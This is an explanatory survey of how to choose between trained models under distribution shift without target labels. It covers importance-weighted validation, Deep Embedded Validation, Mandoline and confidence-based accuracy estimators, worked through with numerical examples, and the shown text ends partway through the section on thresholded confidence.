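# Choosing models under distribution shift without target labels, and why the methods are hard to carry over to language model generation

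## Why a validation set can pick the wrong model

Model selection means choosing one trained model from several. The candidates may be different architectures, copies of one network trained under different settings, or checkpoints, which are versions of the same network saved at different points in its training. The usual procedure is to hold back some labelled examples, called the validation set, score every candidate on them and keep the one with the highest score. When labelled data are scarce, practitioners often use cross-validation instead. They split the data into several parts, train on all but one, score on the part left out, repeat until every part has been left out once, and average the scores.

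Both procedures assume that the data the model will be used on resemble the data at hand, which is often false. For example, a hospital may want to use a chest X-ray model that other hospitals developed on their own machines and patients, but have no radiologist free to label a test set. It must then choose among several models using labelled scans from elsewhere and unlabelled scans of its own. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for models that pick an answer from a fixed list. These methods are much harder to apply to language models that write free text.

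### Risk and selection regret

The source distribution is the one that the training and labelled validation data come from. The target distribution is the one on which the user will run the chosen model. Its inputs are usually available, but its labels are not.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". It normally outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class, called a class probability, and picks the class with the highest one. These probabilities are useful as evidence only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answer is correct. As an example, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a perfectly calibrated classifier that returns 0.95 for the positive class, which leaves a 5% chance that the input is negative. A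 calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. One that returns 0.60 for every input and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but of little use. Calibration also depends on the distribution, so a model that is calibrated on source data may be miscalibrated on target data.

Comparing models requires a loss function L, which sets a penalty for each answer. The risk of a model f on a distribution is its expected loss there, R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], where x is an input and y its true label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. A validation score estimates the source risk, but the user needs the target risk. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average loss on a large source sample approaches the target risk when the source and target distributions are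 the same. When they differ, a larger source sample only gives a better estimate of the source risk.

Selection regret is the best candidate's target score minus the chosen candidate's. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity, written as a difference in average loss. Computing regret requires the true target labels. Researchers can report it on benchmarks, where they have the labels and hide them from the method, but a user in the field who lacks those labels cannot compute it.

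### Two models that change places

Suppose a task's inputs are either easy or hard. The source data are 80% easy and 20% hard, and the target data are 20% easy and 80% hard. Model A is better on easy inputs, and model B is better on hard ones.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 67% |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 87% | 78% |

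The source accuracy of A is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88, against 87 for B, so a team that selects by validation accuracy picks A. On the target data, A scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 and B scores 78, so the selection regret is 11 points. Each model is as accurate as before on easy items and on hard items, and only the mixture of the two has changed.

If h is the share of hard items, A scores 95 − 35h and B scores 90 − 15h, so A is better when h is below 0.25 and B is better when h is above it. In the source data h is 0.20, and A leads by one point. With a small validation set, sampling noise could hide that lead and result in B being chosen by luck, but with a very large one, we would almost certainly choose A, which is the wrong model for the target data.

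The numbers are invented, but in practice candidate models often have nearly the same validation score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined training pipelines in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics, and found that models with equivalent held-out scores could behave very differently under tests that imitate conditions of use. In some cases the models differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines things like a network's starting weights. The validation score cannot separate such models. Kay and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that a validation set from another distribution is not, in general, a reliable basis for selection.

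### Estimating accuracy is not the same as ranking

This literature uses similar names for two different tasks. One is to estimate a single model's target accuracy, for example to decide whether it is good enough to use. The other is to rank several candidates, or just to find the best one. A method that is good at one task is not necessarily good at the other.

In the example, the true target accuracies are 67% for A and 78% for B. An estimator that reports 57% and 68% is ten points too low for both models but still ranks B first. One that reports 73% and 72% is off by only six points for each model but ranks A first, and choosing A loses 11 points of target accuracy. An error common to all candidates cancels out in the comparison. *K2P* (2026), which analyses selection by a label-free proxy for accuracy, shows the same result formally, in that a shift affects the choice through its relative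 effect on the candidates. If the proxy and the true score have different best candidates, more evaluation data make the ranking more precise but do not reduce the bias.

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve label-free measures on two tasks, estimating one model's accuracy across many datasets and ranking many models on one dataset. One measure is the share of inputs on which a classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. For three networks trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, it closely tracked each network's accuracy across many altered test sets, with an average R² of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When they used it to rank 65 networks on one heavily noised version of the same images, the rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.22, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.11 on tumour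 slides from the Camelyon17 collection, but 0.99 on a re-collected version of the ImageNet photographs. These results show that good estimates for one model across datasets are weak evidence about the order of many models on one dataset. The drop from 0.90 to 0.22 doesn't measure how much harder ranking is, because R² and rank correlation are different statistics computed over different things.

A method can rank models almost correctly and still pick the wrong one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the hospital problem described above, using six chest X-ray models and three shifts between hospitals, and reports rank correlations of up to 0.943. With six models and no ties, swapping two neighbours in the order gives exactly 0.943. The user loses nothing if the swapped models are the fifth and sixth, but if they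 are the first and second, the user gets the second-best model, and the regret is the performance gap between the two.

The tasks also differ in how much effort they take. Some methods label only a small number of target examples, chosen to be the most informative. Kay and colleagues found that choosing which examples to label in order to identify the best candidate uses labels much more efficiently than estimating every candidate's loss separately and picking the lowest.

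### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between source and target. Researchers sort shifts by which part of that distribution stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, the training photographs show a dog on grass and the later ones show a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, but the correct label is still "dog". The two-model example is also a covariate shift if an item's difficulty is a property of the input and each item's correct label stays the same.

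In label shift, by contrast, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) uses causes of death as an example. The causes may occur in different proportions among people who die in hospital and people who die at home, but a given disease tends to produce similar symptoms in both places.

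Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now calls for a different label. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, mention recommender systems trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, where preferences may differ considerably. If two people with the same age and viewing history like different films because they live in different countries, the relation between input and label learned from US users no longer holds.

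The same observations can imply different accuracies under different kinds of shift. Suppose that half of the people in the source data are ill, and that 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy cough. A classifier that labels people as ill if they cough and healthy otherwise is right 80% of the time. In the target data, 78% of people cough. Under covariate shift, people who cough still have a 75% chance of being ill, and people who don't still have an 87.5% chance of being healthy, so the accuracy falls to about 78%. Under label shift, the ill and the healthy cough at the same rates as before, so 80% of people must now be ill, and the accuracy rises to 86%. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) make the same point with two overlapping bell curves in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A method that assumes one kind of shift can be wrong under the other,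 and the inputs alone can't be used to tell which applies.

### Why no label-free rule always works

The difficulty extends to the choice between models. Suppose the task in the two-model example has only two possible labels, so whenever A and B disagree, exactly one of them is right. In the world described so far, A scores 67% on the target data and B scores 78%. Now suppose a second world has the same source data and the same target inputs, but the labels are flipped on all the target inputs where A and B disagree, and only on those. A is now right on the disagreements that B had right before, and vice versa, so A scores 78% and B scores 67%.

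A selection rule without target labels has the same data available in both worlds: the labelled source examples, the target inputs, and the outputs of A and B on both. It therefore picks the same model in both worlds, and in one of them that model is 11 points worse than the other. Randomising does not solve the problem. If the rule picks A with probability p, its expected regret is 11p points in the first world and 11(1 − p) in the second. The larger of the two is always at least 5.5 points, and a coin toss achieves that minimum. Collecting more target inputs does not help either, because they are also the same in both worlds.

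Garg and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the accuracy of one classifier. Without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one P(y | x) on the target. If two remain possible, the proof constructs a classifier that, wherever they differ, predicts a class that is less likely under the first than under the second. Its error is strictly larger under the first, but the observable data are the same under both. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example in which a learner cannot determine whether to project the points onto the horizontal or the vertical axis, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data it has, because the two possibilities differ only in how the target points are labelled.

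The second world is contrived, since its labels flip exactly where two particular models disagree. Few real shifts are so unfavourable, and the theorems do not imply otherwise. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, and states that the result does not mean label-free methods fail on every shift. Assuming covariate shift, label shift or a bound on how far the distributions differ can rule out enough possible worlds to restore guarantees. Covariate shift, for instance, excludes the second world wherever the source data contain the disputed inputs, because the source labels already show which model is right about them. But the unlabelled data cannot confirm that the assumption holds. A method that does well on a benchmark does so partly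 because of the kind of shift in that benchmark, and the next shift a user meets may be of another kind.

However, choosing between models can require less information than estimating their accuracy. In the two-model example, it is enough to know that the accuracies on easy and hard items carry over to the target data and that more than a quarter of the target items are hard.

Every method therefore makes an assumption about the shift or about the models, and the four main families make different ones. Reweighting the validation set assumes covariate shift and multiplies each source example's loss by an importance weight, which is the target density of its input divided by the source density. Estimating accuracy from a classifier's confidence assumes that the link between confidence and correctness still holds after the shift. Simulating new labels with the parametric bootstrap relies on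 a fitted model of the label given the input. Methods that use source accuracy and agreement between models rely on patterns that hold across many models.

### From classes to generated text

All four families started from outputs that one can mark right or wrong against a label. A language model instead computes, given a prompt, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling, the same prompt can produce a different text each time.

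For some prompts, such as a sum, the result is easy to check. For a summary or a letter, there is usually at best a reference answer, a text that a person has written or approved as a good response. A generated summary can share few words with the reference answer and be just as good, or share most of them and get the main fact wrong. Target labels are therefore harder to supply for open-ended generation than for classification, because even when someone has time to label, a person, a program or another model must score the quality of each text.

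## Reweighting the validation set, 2000–2021

The oldest of the four families keeps the labelled source examples but changes how much each one counts. If hard items are four times as common in the target data as in the source data, each hard validation item counts four times. Pollsters do much the same when they reach too few young people and give more weight to the ones they did reach.

### Why weighting recovers the target risk

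Write p_s(x) and p_t(x) for the source and target densities of an input x. The importance weight is w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x). Multiplying the loss by this weight and averaging over the source distribution gives

E_s[w(x) L(f(x), y)]
= ∫∫ [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] L(f(x), y) P(y | x) p_s(x) dy dx
= ∫∫ L(f(x), y) P(y | x) p_t(x) dy dx
= R_t(f),

where R_t(f) is the target risk. The source density cancels, and what remains is an average over target inputs.

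The derivation needs two conditions. First, the source and target must have the same P(y | x), because the second line uses the source's and the last step treats it as the target's. This is the definition of covariate shift. Second, p_s(x) must be above zero wherever p_t(x) is, or the cancellation fails. In other words, the support of the source distribution (the set of inputs that can occur in it) must cover the target's. If the target hospital has a type of scanner that no source hospital has, the weighted average leaves out that scanner's images.

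In the two-model example, easy items make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so their weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Hard items have a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Of 1,000 source items, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Model A gets 760 easy and 120 hard items right, so its weighted accuracy is (760 × 0.25 + 120 × 4) / 1,000 = 67%. Model B gets 720 easy and 150 hard items right, so its weighted accuracy is (720 × 0.25 + 150 × 4) / 1,000 = 78%. These are the true target accuracies, so a team that selects by weighted accuracy picks B without using any target labels.

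### From weighted likelihood to weighted cross-validation

Physicists were already using importance weights in simulations in the 1940s. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied them to fitting statistical models under covariate shift. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Shimodaira weighted each observation's contribution to the log-likelihood and asked which weights give the best predictions on the target. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relation, the best weight in large samples is the density ratio. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between these two.

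When we fit a straight line to a curve, the best line depends on which part of the curve the data cover, so we should give more weight to the part where the target inputs lie. If the true relation is itself a straight line, the same line is best everywhere, and unequal weights only add noise.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used the weights to choose between models as well as to fit them. Their procedure has three steps:

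1. Estimate w(x) for every labelled source example.
2. Run cross-validation on each candidate setting as usual, but multiply the loss on each left-out example by that example's weight before averaging.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest weighted average.

If the candidates are already trained, as in the chest X-ray example, weighting their losses on one held-out source set is enough.

With the true weights, the expected value of the leave-one-out version exactly equals the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof applies the identity above to the left-out example, so the result holds for any loss function, model or training method. Earlier corrections for covariate shift did not cover classification.

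The first experiment compared eleven ways of fitting a straight line to a curve, each raising the importance weights to a different power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the weights and a power of 1 applies them in full. Most source inputs were smaller than most target inputs. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing the power with hindsight gave an average squared error of 0.069 on the target. Weighted cross-validation gave 0.077, an average regret of 0.008, and ordinary cross-validation gave 0.356, an average regret of 0.287. The gap was smaller in a two-class problem, where the error rate was 9.0% with hindsight, 10.8% with weighted cross-validation and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation.

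The results on real data were more modest. Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation on 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, where a classifier used scalp signals to predict which of two movements the person intended. The source data came from one recording session and the target data from a later one. The settings chose by weighted cross-validation beat those chosen by ordinary cross-validation on three sets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and did equally well on the other eleven. Sugiyama and colleagues also warn that an unbiased estimate of risk may still select poorly, because the estimate also has variance.

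Shimodaira's result implies that a model flexible enough to match the true relation doesn't need weights during fitting. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* points out that a model can also be too flexible, which makes its predictions vary widely from sample to sample. The level of flexibility therefore has to be chosen, usually by cross-validation, and covariate shift biases the cross-validation score even if the model didn't need weights during fitting.

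### Estimating the weights from unlabelled inputs

The proof assumes known weights, but in practice one has only a sample of inputs from each distribution. One can estimate the two densities separately and divide to get the weights, but this works poorly when inputs have many features, because the densities are then hard to estimate and dividing by a small, badly estimated density magnifies the error.

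Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, proposed fitting the ratio w(x) directly. Their method, KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure), represents w(x) as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on up to 100 of the target inputs. It chooses the heights of the bumps to maximise the average of log w(x) over the target inputs, under the constraint that w(x) averages 1 over the source inputs. Without the constraint, larger weights would always raise the average. Multiplying w(x) by the source density gives an estimate of the target density, and maximising the average minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the target density and this estimate. KLIEP sets the width of the bumps by cross-validation on target inputs, which are usually plentiful and need no labels.

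They compared ways of estimating the weights on nine data sets with 7 to 21 features, using 100 labelled source examples each time and applying the weights both to train models and to choose their settings. With the error of unweighted training set at 1.00, the average target error was 0.94 with KLIEP and 1.07 with separately estimated densities. An earlier direct method, kernel mean matching, ranged from 0.98 to 1.20 depending on its kernel width, which it included no method for choosing. Poorly estimated weights can therefore do worse than no weights. KLIEP's 6% gain is small compared with the standard deviation between repetitions, which was about a third of the error.

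A second approach turns the problem into classification. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, derived a method of this general kind, which models neither input distribution explicitly. In its simplest form, one pools n_s source inputs with n_t target inputs and trains a classifier to tell which distribution each came from. Let g(x) be the probability that the input came from the target. By Bayes' rule, g(x) = n_t p_t(x) / [n_t p_t(x) + n_s p_s(x)], and rearranging gives

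w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × g(x) / [1 − g(x)].

In the two-model example with equal numbers of items from each distribution, a hard item has an 80% chance of coming from the target, so its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An easy item has a 20% chance, so its weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

The formula requires the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated, especially near 1. With equal sample sizes, a g(x) of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight. In the KLIEP comparison, a logistic regression classifier used this way had an average error of 1.06, again worse than no weighting.

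### How many examples the weighted set is worth

Weighting removes bias at the price of variance. In the two-model example, 200 hard items carry 80% of the total weight, so the result depends mostly on them. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so 1,000 validation items have an effective sample size of about 308. The standard error of model A's accuracy is about 1.0 point for the unweighted source score and about 2.8 points for the weighted score normalized by the sum of the weights.

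That is still accurate enough to detect the 11-point gap between A and B. If the two models err independently within each group of items, the standard error of the weighted difference is about 3.7 points. With 100 validation items, it would be about 12 points, which is larger than the gap, and the team would often pick A by chance.

The loss grows quickly with the size of the shift. Suppose each of d independent features is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in the source and target, and its target mean is δ standard deviations from its source mean. The mean squared weight is then e^(dδ²).

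| Features that shift | Shift in each, in standard deviations | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 779 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 368 |
| 1 | 2 | 54.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 82 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 148 | 7 |

A shift of half a standard deviation is mild in one feature, but when all twenty features shift that much, reweighting leaves the equivalent of seven examples. Estimating the weights is a separate difficulty. In an artificial test of KLIEP, the number of features rose from 1 to 20 but only one of them shifted, by one standard deviation. The mean squared value of the true weights stayed at 2.72, yet the error rose sharply for the method that estimates the two densities separately.

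Weighting can still help when the effective sample is small. In the straight-line experiment above, the mean squared weight is about 15, so the 150 source examples gave an effective sample of only about ten. Weighted cross-validation still did far better than ordinary cross-validation because it removed such a large bias.

For some shifts the variance is infinite. This happens when both distributions are normal and the target's variance is at least twice the source's, because the mean squared weight is then infinite, even though every target input could occur in the source. Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, simulated data with 50 features whose standard deviation was up to twice as large in the target as in the source, or four times the variance. Ordinary cross-validation got much worse as the spread grew, but weighting would not have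 fixed this at the largest spread.

The effective sample size can also fail to reveal that a sample covers the target poorly. If a source sample happens to contain no hard items, all its weights are equal, so its effective size equals its actual size, even though it provides no information about most of the target.

A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, which reduces variance but brings back some bias. In the example, capping the weight of hard items at 2 raises the effective sample size from 308 to 424. Dividing by the new sum of weights gives estimates of about 72% for A and 80% for B. Both are too high because the capped weights correspond to a target in which only two-thirds of the items are hard, but B still ranks first.

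Capping the weights does not fix missing support. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two features, only one of which affects the loss. The irrelevant feature lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. No source example falls inside the target's support, so every weight is zero and the estimated loss is zero too. Weighting on the relevant feature alone would have worked. The same problem may arise with medical scans if a classifier can recognise the hospital from a marking that has no bearing on the diagnosis. The two main repairs to the method therefore change what the weights are computed on.

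### Deep Embedded Validation: weighting learned features

The first fix came from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a network trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, often with an extra objective that makes its internal representations of the two similar. These methods have settings to tune, and a badly tuned network can do worse than one trained on source data alone. In a poster on their method, You and colleagues describe the source risk as a highly biased guide for this tuning, and importance-weighted cross-validation as unstable because its variance is unbounded.

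Deep Embedded Validation, which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, computes the density ratio on the network's learned features instead of the raw inputs. For an image of many thousands of pixels, these features are a much shorter list of numbers, and if adaptation has brought the source and target features closer together, the weights are less extreme. The researchers claim that the method gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk with bounded variance.

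The method then reduces the variance further with a control variate, a second quantity whose true average is known. Here the weight itself can play that role, because it averages exactly 1 over the source distribution. The corrected estimate is

mean(w × L) − c × [mean(w) − 1].

The bracket is zero on average, so for a fixed c the correction adds no bias. If the validation set contains too many hard items, both the weighted loss and the mean weight come out too high, and the correction lowers the estimate. The best c is the covariance of w × L and w, divided by the variance of w. For model A in the two-model example, c is about 0.42, and the correction reduces the standard error of the weighted error rate from 3.4 to 2.8 points on 1,000 items. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives nearly the same reduction.

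The covariate-shift assumption may hold for inputs but fail for features, because features discard information that can be needed to predict the label. Suppose adaptation has placed the target's tumour scans among the source's healthy ones in feature space. The source and target features then have similar distributions, so the weights are all close to 1 and the estimate is close to the source risk, even though the network misses the tumours. Each candidate also has its own features and therefore its own weights, so errors in the weights may not cancel in a comparison between candidates.

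### Mandoline: weighting over slices

Mandoline (2021) relies on the user's knowledge of what has changed. The user writes slicing functions, which are short rules that return yes or no for each input, such as whether a photograph is blurry or whether a sentence contains the word "not". Mandoline then weights each validation example by how often its pattern of results occurs in the target data, divided by how often that pattern occurs in the source data. In the two-model example, one function that separates easy items from hard ones would be enough.

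Chen and colleagues fit the weights with a variant of KLIEP that allows for correlations between slices and lets the user state how often each rule is wrong. The number of answer patterns is finite, so the weights cannot grow without limit, as they can on raw inputs. Their error bound has one term for relevant changes that the slices miss, one for misjudged noise in the rules, and one that, unlike the other two, shrinks as the samples grow.

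Mandoline did well when its slices fully described the shift. In one test, a network classified faces as male or female, and blurry photographs rose from 1% of the source data to 30% of the target data. With blurriness as the only slice, Mandoline's estimate of the network's target accuracy was off by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.53 for weights from a classifier trained to tell source from target and 1.74 for the unweighted source accuracy. On online comments where the mix of identity groups mentioned had changed, the classifier weights did better, with an error of 0.03 points against Mandoline's 0.12.

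A harder test used eight language classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The source was SNLI, a single-genre collection of sentence pairs, and the target was the more varied MNLI. The slices recorded the model's predicted class and how evenly it spread its probability over the classes. Mandoline's average error was 3.6 points, compared with 5.5 for classifier weights and 6.2 for no weighting. When Chen and colleagues merged two of the three classes, all the ordinary weighting methods did worse than no weighting.

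They also ranked the eight models and reported a Kendall rank correlation of 0.786 with the true order. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Eight models form 28 pairs, so without ties 0.786 means 25 right and 3 wrong. All three errors were among the top three models, which form only three pairs, so Mandoline must have reversed their order. A user who took its first choice would have got the third-best model, but the regret would have been small because the three were within about one point of each other.

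The method's accuracy depends on the choice of slices. Chen and colleagues tested this on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. The second sentence does not follow from the first in half of the HANS pairs, but in only 1.7% of such pairs in SNLI. They moved 1% of HANS into the source so that it contained some examples like those in the target. With word overlap as the only slice, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding three more sets of slices reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the output of a source-or-target classifier as another slice reduced it to 0.6. Without target labels, a user could not tell which of these combinations of slices was good enough.

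### When more than the inputs changes

All of these methods assume that P(y | x) stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies change, and Sugiyama and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that weighted cross-validation still works if the weight becomes P_t(y) / P_s(y), the target frequency of a class divided by its source frequency.

In the earlier cough example, the two kinds of weight reproduce the two accuracies, about 78% under covariate shift and 86% under label shift. The share of people who cough rises from 60% to 78%, so under covariate shift those who cough have a weight of 0.78 / 0.60 = 1.3 and the others 0.22 / 0.40 = 0.55. Under label shift, solving 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78 gives the new share of ill people, q = 0.8. The ill then have a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and the healthy 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

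Labels can also be missing from the source in a non-random way. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, and a hospital may learn a diagnosis only if a doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem in combination with covariate shift. Let D be 1 for source examples with a label and 0 for the rest, and let π(x) be the probability that a source example with input x has one. The target risk is then

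R_t(f) = E_s[w(x) × (D / π(x)) × L(f(x), y)].

The first factor corrects for the change in inputs and the second for the gaps in labelling. Multiplying them can shrink the effective sample a great deal. In the two-model example, suppose the source has labels for 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. The weights become 0.25 / 0.9 = 0.28 for easy items and 4 / 0.3 = 13.3 for hard ones, and 1,000 source items with 780 labels give an effective sample size of about 93.

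Ulichney and Coston reduce the dependence on weights by also fitting a model that predicts the loss from the input. Averaging its predictions over the target inputs gives a second estimate of the target risk, which they combine with the weighted estimate. In experiments on intensive-care records, the combined estimator tracked the true target risk more closely than either methods that correct for only one of the two problems or simpler combinations of both corrections.

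Their approach still requires P(y | x) to be the same in source and target. It also requires that, among source examples with the same recorded features, the chance of having a label does not depend on the outcome. The second condition fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell but does not record that impression. Ulichney and Coston note that neither assumption can be tested directly from the observed data.

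## Estimating accuracy from a classifier's confidence, from 2021

A classifier's own probabilities also provide information about its target accuracy. If a network gives high probabilities to its answers on last year's scans and much lower ones on this year's, its accuracy has probably fallen. Methods that use this information need the classifier's outputs on the unlabelled target inputs and usually a labelled source validation set. They don't need importance weights, so they avoid estimating densities over many features, but they depend on confidence still being related to correctness after the shift.

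### Average confidence

A classifier's confidence in an answer is the highest of its class probabilities. Over n target inputs, the average confidence is

AC_t = (1/n) Σ max_j p_j(x_i),

where p_j(x_i) is the probability that the classifier gives to class j for input x_i. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the target, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and more so after a shift. Training fits their probabilities to source data and does little to constrain them on unfamiliar inputs. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the confidence. One can choose the constant that gives the best calibration on source data, but the target data may need a different one. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen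 Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier large study in which such corrections seldom worked well under shift.

Model A from the two-model example has 88% accuracy on the source and 67% on the target. If its average confidence is 92% on the source and 81% on the target, then average confidence overstates its accuracy by 4 points on the source and 14 on the target.

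Guillory and colleagues measured how far average confidence was from true accuracy for twelve kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested the networks on six image sets with natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and re-collected photographs. The mean error was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points when they assumed that accuracy would stay the same as on the source data. Average confidence was therefore informative, although too optimistic. Its error was below 5 points on the video frames and one of the re-collected sets, but much larger on sketches and renditions.

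### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed using the fall in average confidence to predict the fall in accuracy. In the simplest version, the two are equal:

estimated target accuracy = Acc_s − (AC_s − AC_t),

where Acc_s and AC_s are the accuracy and average confidence on source validation data. The term in brackets is the difference of confidences. For model A, the estimate is 88 − (92 − 81) = 77%.

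Rearranging the formula gives AC_t − (AC_s − Acc_s), which is the average target confidence minus the overconfidence on the source. The estimate is therefore exact if the classifier is equally overconfident on both distributions. Model A's overconfidence grew by 10 points, so its estimate is 10 points too high. If a classifier is calibrated on the source, the correction is zero and the estimate equals the average target confidence.

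A second version estimates how much accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence. One makes altered copies of the source images, for example by adding noise or blur, and keeps the original labels. One then records the falls in average confidence and accuracy for each altered set, and fits a straight line to these pairs. If accuracy fell by two points for every one-point fall in confidence, model A's 11-point fall in confidence would predict a 22-point fall in accuracy, to 66%.

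On the natural shifts, the simple version was off by 7.2 points on average and the fitted version by 5.0. Guillory and colleagues also fitted lines to several measures of the distance between source and target features. When the test shifts were also artificial, one of these measures, the Fréchet distance, had the same error as the difference of confidences, 3.9 points, but on natural shifts it did worse than plain average confidence. Lines fitted to artificial corruptions therefore predict accuracy on natural shifts poorly when they use the distance between features, and better when they use confidence.

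On two kinds of artificial blur, the difference of confidences gave worse estimates than average confidence did. It helped little with networks trained on corrupted images, and not at all with one of them. Guillory and colleagues suspect that the altered copies were a poor guide for these networks, which had learned to cope with such changes.

The errors were largest on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that researchers selected because a classifier got them wrong. Average confidence was off by 47.6 points, and the fitted difference of confidences was off by 38.9. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced the error to 29.3 points, which is still too large to be of much use.

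### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Compute the classifier's confidence on every source validation example.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of source examples below t equals the source error rate.
3. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target examples with confidence above t.

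Model A has 88% accuracy on the source data, so its threshold is set so that 12% of source examples have confidence below it. If 30% of target examples fall below the same threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 70%. Its actual target accuracy is 67%.

The estimate depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a classifier gave 0.99 wherever it should give 0.9, and 0.9 wherever it should give 0.7, the threshold would move with the scores and the same examples would fall below it, but average confidence would change a great deal. Garg and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the highest probability with the negative entropy of all the class probabilities, which is high when nearly all the probability is on one class.

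Garg and colleagues tested the method on artificial corruptions, re-collected datasets and new subpopulations. The data included handwritten digits, the CIFAR and ImageNet photographs, and WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications. The baselines included average confidence, the difference of confidences and importance weighting. They report that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. *On orderings of probability vectors and unsupervised performance estimation* later extended the theory and tested the method on language datasets.

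Thresholding had a smaller advantage in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Across 18 groups of image test sets, it was off by 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.3 for average confidence, 12.7 for the difference of confidences and 13.8 for importance weighting. The difference of confidences did slightly worse than average confidence. This can happen if networks are somewhat underconfident on the source, because the correction then raises an estimate that is already too high.

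### When thresholding is exact

Call an answer confident if it is above the threshold. The estimate counts all confident answers, right or wrong. The accuracy counts all correct answers, confident or not. Confident correct answers appear in both, so subtracting one from the other gives

estimate − accuracy = P_t(confident and wrong) − P_t(unconfident and correct).

The choice of t makes the two terms on the right equal on the source validation set. If they are also equal on the target, the estimate is exact. The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones, as long as the number of wrong answers above it equals the number of right answers below it.

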